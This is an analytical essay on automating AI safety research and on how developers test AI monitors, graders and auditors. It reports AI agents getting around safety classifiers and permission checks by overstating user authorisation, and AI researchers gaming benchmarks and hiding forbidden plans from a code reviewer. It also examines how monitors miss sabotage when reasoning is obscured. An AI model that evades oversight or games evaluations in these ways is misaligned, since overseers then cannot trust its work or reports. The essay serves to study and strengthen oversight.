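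They think existing oversight methods don't solve this problem either. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a chain of deductions that a judge can check one by one. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, and a judge could get each one right but still combine them wrongly. They suggest, among other things, having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. Fewer studies would be easier to combine, but any errors in the original research could carry over.

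### Smaller steps and more varied evaluators

Supporters of the plan could reply that small steps in capability keep each judgement manageable, because agent N would know most of what agent N+1 can do and could correct small problems before they grew. This helps if difficulty rises smoothly, but a small gain in general ability could include a skill that invalidates earlier tests, such as the ability to manipulate training. Smaller steps also mean more handovers, each with its own risk, and can't remove a blind spot that every agent has had since the start.

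Using varied evaluators addresses the blind spots more directly. Clymer proposes agents trained in different ways, and Greenblatt suggests combining several approaches where experts disagree about how to weigh evidence. Variety helps only if the evaluators make different mistakes, and leading AI judges from different companies often make the same ones.

Agents may also be worst at catching errors they share with the systems they review. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models are more likely to adopt an outside source's error when they already find the wrong answer plausible. If agent N reviews work by a closely related system, it may accept the same mistakes it would have made itself.

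People could supply the missing variety, but the benefit depends on how they work with the agents. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) models a person who checks an AI system's list of flaws and looks for any it missed. Suppose the person would find 85% of the flaws alone and the AI system finds 65%. If reading the AI system's list halves the person's chance of noticing each remaining flaw, the two find about 80% together, fewer than the person would alone. The AI system would have to find about 74% for the pair to match the person alone. If the two worked separately and then combined their lists, they would find about 95%, assuming they missed flaws independently.

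### Discounting AI research

A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* doubted that people would be so overconfident, because they would know that AI-written research contains hidden faults and would give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would, so the main harm would be lost productivity.

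That would reduce the danger, but people need to consider how likely the checks are to fail together as well as how good each one is. If they assume each of three checks misses 30% of faults instead of 10%, but still multiply the rates, they get a combined miss rate of 2.7%. With ten checks, they get 0.0006%. If the checks share a blind spot, the true rate is 10% in both cases. Another commenter had been building a display that shows which projects use the same assumptions or data, but hadn't yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

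### Human researchers make mistakes too

Clymer and Greenblatt both compare the agents with human researchers. Experts in AI safety disagree strongly, which some people take as a sign that the judgement required is too difficult to hand over to the agents. Greenblatt replies that human researchers would face the same difficulty, so it is no reason to prefer them. He expects agents with the judgement of any of several thoughtful experts would do acceptably well, even though those experts disagree a great deal.

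This is a good reply to anyone who wants people to do the same research on the same schedule, but a weaker one to anyone who would rather wait. Suppose human researchers would wrongly approve a dangerous successor 10% of the time and agents 8% of the time. If someone has to decide now, the agents are the better choice. But an 8% risk could still be far too high if developers could postpone the successor until they had better evidence.

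The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bowkis and colleagues want an assessment that gives an accurate probability, so that developers know when to stop. Greenblatt asks when deferring is better than the alternatives, and accepts that deferring could be the best option when there is too little time, even if it is extremely risky. They also disagree on a point of fact. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's, while Clymer expects well-trained agents to do at least as well as the people they replace.

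### Which disagreements could experiments settle?

Several of these disagreements are empirical, and Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that bear on them.

| Question | Possible experiment |
|---|---|
| Does good research judgement carry over to harder problems? | Give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends |
| Can agents and people find hidden errors in AI-written research? | Have one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another looks for them with an agent's help |
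| Can agents combine evidence that isn't independent? | Ask them to predict groups of related events and compare the predictions with what happened |
| Which ways of working together give the most accurate results? | Have non-experts and agents work on problems that experts can mark, using different review methods |

The first two experiments could also show how often agents and people miss the same errors. Developers could test the basin of good deference more directly by giving an agent a known flaw in judgement, having it help train a successor, and measuring whether the successor has more or less of that flaw. If the flaw grew over several generations, that would be strong evidence against a basin for that kind of agent and task. It would be encouraging if the flaw shrank, though the test would only cover flaws that developers already know how to recognise.

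All these experiments need problems whose answers people can eventually establish. They could show that the plan fails earlier than its supporters expect, or that it works as far as people can check. Beyond that point, supporters and critics are both extrapolating. No experiment can determine how much risk is acceptable, or whether developers should compare the agents with human researchers working under the same deadline or with a delay.

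## How do AI developers check new AI evaluators today?

Anthropic already uses Claude models to audit new Claude models, monitor them as they work, and estimate how much of the company's research they do. A new Claude release can therefore change both the evaluator and the system it evaluates.

### Audits and monitors

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. An automated behavioural audit supplies some of the evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour in this audit than Claude Opus 5, but less than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

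Small differences like these depend on the evaluator. In Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, an AI model called the auditor invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. A newer auditor might provoke more bad behaviour, and a newer judge might be stricter. Developers could detect a change in the judge with an anchor set of saved conversations, but to measure the auditor's effect, they would have to run the old and new auditors on a model that hasn't changed.

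Anthropic has tested whether its Claude graders rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the effect was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. This is good evidence that the label alone hardly affects the newer graders. But because the test changes only the label, it can't detect the bias that Goel and colleagues found, in which judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own.

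Anthropic also monitors Claude agents while they work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. An online monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked more than 21,000 of the month's roughly one billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious reach a person.

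These counts don't show how accurate the monitors are. If the online monitor blocks fewer actions after a model update, the new agents may be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing more. The 50 cases that people read can reveal false alarms but not misses. To estimate misses, people would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but serious problems may be very rare. If one in 100,000 of these transcripts contained a serious problem, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

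A much cheaper way to test a monitor is to plant attacks and see whether it catches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has attacked Anthropic's monitors to look for weaknesses that the company's own tests might miss. METR's report was 26 pages long, according to 4o4-ai. Anthropic received the full report, and only some METR staff received a redacted version, so outsiders can't see how often the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had described many of the tested systems in a risk report on Opus 4.6. The monitors would need new tests if Anthropic changed them or used them on more capable agents.

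Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the company's own evaluation of its offline monitoring and Claude's review of the risk assessment. As part of its case that its new models are safe, Anthropic argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. It also lists reasons this might be wrong, including that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

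There is some evidence that the monitors work on real cases. They caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks on rare occasions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases don't show what share of such behaviour the monitors catch.

### When the monitored model changes

An unchanged monitor can become less accurate when the model it watches changes. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

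Suppose a monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts when the agent's reasoning reveals the plan, and 40% when only its actions do. The old agent's reasoning reveals the plan in 90% of attempts, and the new agent's does in 50%.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts where the reasoning reveals the plan | 90% | 50% |
| Attempts the monitor catches | 89.5% | 67.5% |

The share of attempts that the monitor misses rises from 10.5% to 32.5%. An anchor set of the old agent's transcripts wouldn't reveal this, so developers need to repeat the known-answer test with the new agent's transcripts, even if the monitor is the same.

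OpenAI also said that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Before training starts, there are no transcripts from the new model, so any claim that a monitor will work on it is a prediction. Developers could still set the lowest acceptable catch rate before training, test the monitor on early versions of the model during training, and stop training if the monitor falls below that rate.

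HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pre-training of its next generation of models from November to January so that it could first protect its models better against theft and raise its alignment standards. It was also moving dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident, and could last longer.

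### Claude as a safety researcher

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can do some of the research needed to make other models safer. In April 2026, it reported an experiment called *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. However, the method the copies found produced no significant gain on one of Anthropic's production models.

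In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested Claude on faults that existing benchmarks can measure. They chose ten, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user instead of telling the truth. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model:

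1. A copy proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or that get training examples from a larger or leading model.
3. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and checks for a clear loss of general ability.
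5. All five copies can see the score, and they try again for up to 48 hours.

The researchers' score is a geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that makes no progress on one scores zero, even if it does well on the others. This discourages methods that exploit a quirk in a single benchmark.

The best AI methods beat the best human ideas for all seven faults that people worked on. But the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

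### What the held-out tests checked

A method could raise the safety scores without improving the model's behavior on anything else. To detect this, Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers never saw. This benchmark had to test the same cause of the fault with different material. Models trained with the top method outscored the untrained model on it for all ten faults.

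The researchers then ran Petri audits, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. The audits were a more independent test than the held-out scores, which the researchers had used to decide which of the leading methods to audit. The chosen methods reduced bad behaviour for almost every fault, and on larger models too.

This is fairly strong evidence that the improvements extend beyond the benchmarks used in the search. But some held-out material was quite similar to the original. The power-seeking test, for example, used unseen games from the same collection. The tests also can't show whether training caused a fault outside the ten.

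The check on general ability was much weaker. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test was entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score usually had to fall by more than 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every chosen method still passed.

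If training had no effect on this skill, each score would be about equally likely to rise or fall, and all ten would fall by chance only about once in a thousand. The runs weren't fully independent, because they used the same questions and some of the same starting models, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged. A developer who accepts any new overseer that isn't statistically significantly worse has the same problem, and a smaller test makes it easier for a bad overseer to pass.

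Chen and colleagues also had to check the benchmarks, so they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each. A random sample of 25 would contain no wrong labels about 7% of the time if 10% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, and about 28% of the time if 5% were wrong.

AI developers have sometimes replaced a benchmark's own AI judge with a stronger one that could finish in the time available, after checking that it reproduced the original grading. This keeps new scores comparable with old ones but, like any test of agreement with a predecessor, can't show that the stronger judge is more accurate.

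### Who watches the AI researchers?

After each run, a monitor scanned the AI researchers' transcripts, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. Opus 4.8 then read every flagged transcript in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%).

In 26 cases, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data designed to imitate a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to hide a forbidden plan from the code reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from a run with confirmed cheating.

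The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that these checks found. Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the code reviewer and the final judge of suspicious transcripts, so a trick that one copy treated as legitimate might get past the others. Chen and colleagues also say that their AI researchers didn't do much to avoid detection. They could measure how much cheating the monitor misses by planting known examples in some transcripts, preferably including tricks devised by people or another company's model.

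### A weaker model improves a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also tried using a weaker model to improve a stronger one, which is closer to the plan of having each generation of AI help make the next one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, which had been through some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 was slightly less capable, scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, compared with 158 for the early Opus 4.8.

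Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It had to address all ten faults together. The experimenters rejected any solution that made one of the faults significantly worse, made the model better at recognising tests, or made it more likely to refuse harmless requests. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

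The comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did. In the experiments on small models, Petri was a separate test that wasn't used to guide the search. Here, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its Petri score, and 65% is the best of its scores, so some of the apparent improvement could come from chance or from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Anthropic's full safety training also has to address many problems besides these ten.

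The result shows that a slightly weaker model can produce useful training data for a stronger one when something else measures success, but not that Sonnet 5 could have judged Opus 4.8's safety without Petri. Chen and colleagues also warn that new or rare faults may have no benchmark for an AI researcher to improve. They suggest training a model on earlier generations to predict which faults the next generation will have, so people know what to test.

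### Claude rates its own share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude models rated this work on a scale that Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that 26% of its research and development reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none reached AL5.

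The ratings draw on Slack messages and other internal records. Neither Mint nor Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, mentions any comparison with ratings by people. Without one, a reader can't tell how often Claude recognises work that it led, or how often it wrongly says that it led other work. The true share could be higher or lower than 26%:

| Work led by Claude that it rates correctly | Other work it wrongly rates as led by Claude | True share if the index is 26% |
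|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 26% |
| 70% | 1% | 36% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |

A constant tendency to exaggerate can't explain much of the rise, because the index was low in February. If Claude had wrongly claimed 10% of the work it didn't lead that month, the index would have been about 10% even if Claude led nothing. For the last row to be right, Claude must have started exaggerating more between February and August. This could happen if Anthropic used a newer model to rate the August work, or if staff began to describe the same kind of work differently.

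Anthropic could check for the first problem by having one model rate records from both months. To check for the second, people who know the work could rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings. If they rated 400 tasks from August and found a share of 26%, the margin of error would be about 4 points, small enough to distinguish that share from 20% or 36%.

### What METR could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's measurements of its own progress several times. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and the lack of detail in the answers. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

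Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a later, longer review, which METR conducted at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

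Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything in the roughly 100-page report. METR could disclose what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

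ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence.

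The review also led to a dispute about Anthropic's own assessment. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR's central estimate doesn't clearly contradict this. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. But applying the same 80% share to METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.6.

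Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". When Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross it either, thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's report left no basis for confidence in that conclusion. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

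METR's November review measured how fast the models were improving, not how accurately Anthropic's AI evaluators judged them. A language model can grade some of the well-specified tasks. If such a grader became more lenient towards newer models, progress would look faster than it was. METR's earlier attacks on the monitoring systems tested evaluators directly, but the public knows much less about the results.

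METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. It therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic for income, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do a review like this one.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will come from several organisations and have access to systems and data comparable to that of employees. Raj says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he also supports independent evaluators with this kind of access. McCandlish says METR's review began earlier and is separate from Anthropic's programme, though he considers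 it a good example of why such evaluators are useful.

Neither Ghaffary nor Raj reports who will pay the evaluators. If the company pays them or can end their access at will, they may hesitate to publish unwelcome findings. Even employees with full access may not be able to fix what they find. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough.

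The planned duties could include testing AI evaluators, but they don't explicitly require it. An embedded evaluator could plant the same hidden attacks in ordinary agent work before and after each change to a monitor, and plant new ones whenever the agents change. Publishing the share of attacks the monitor caught would reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models, so the company would have less reason to redact that figure than the evidence in METR's report.
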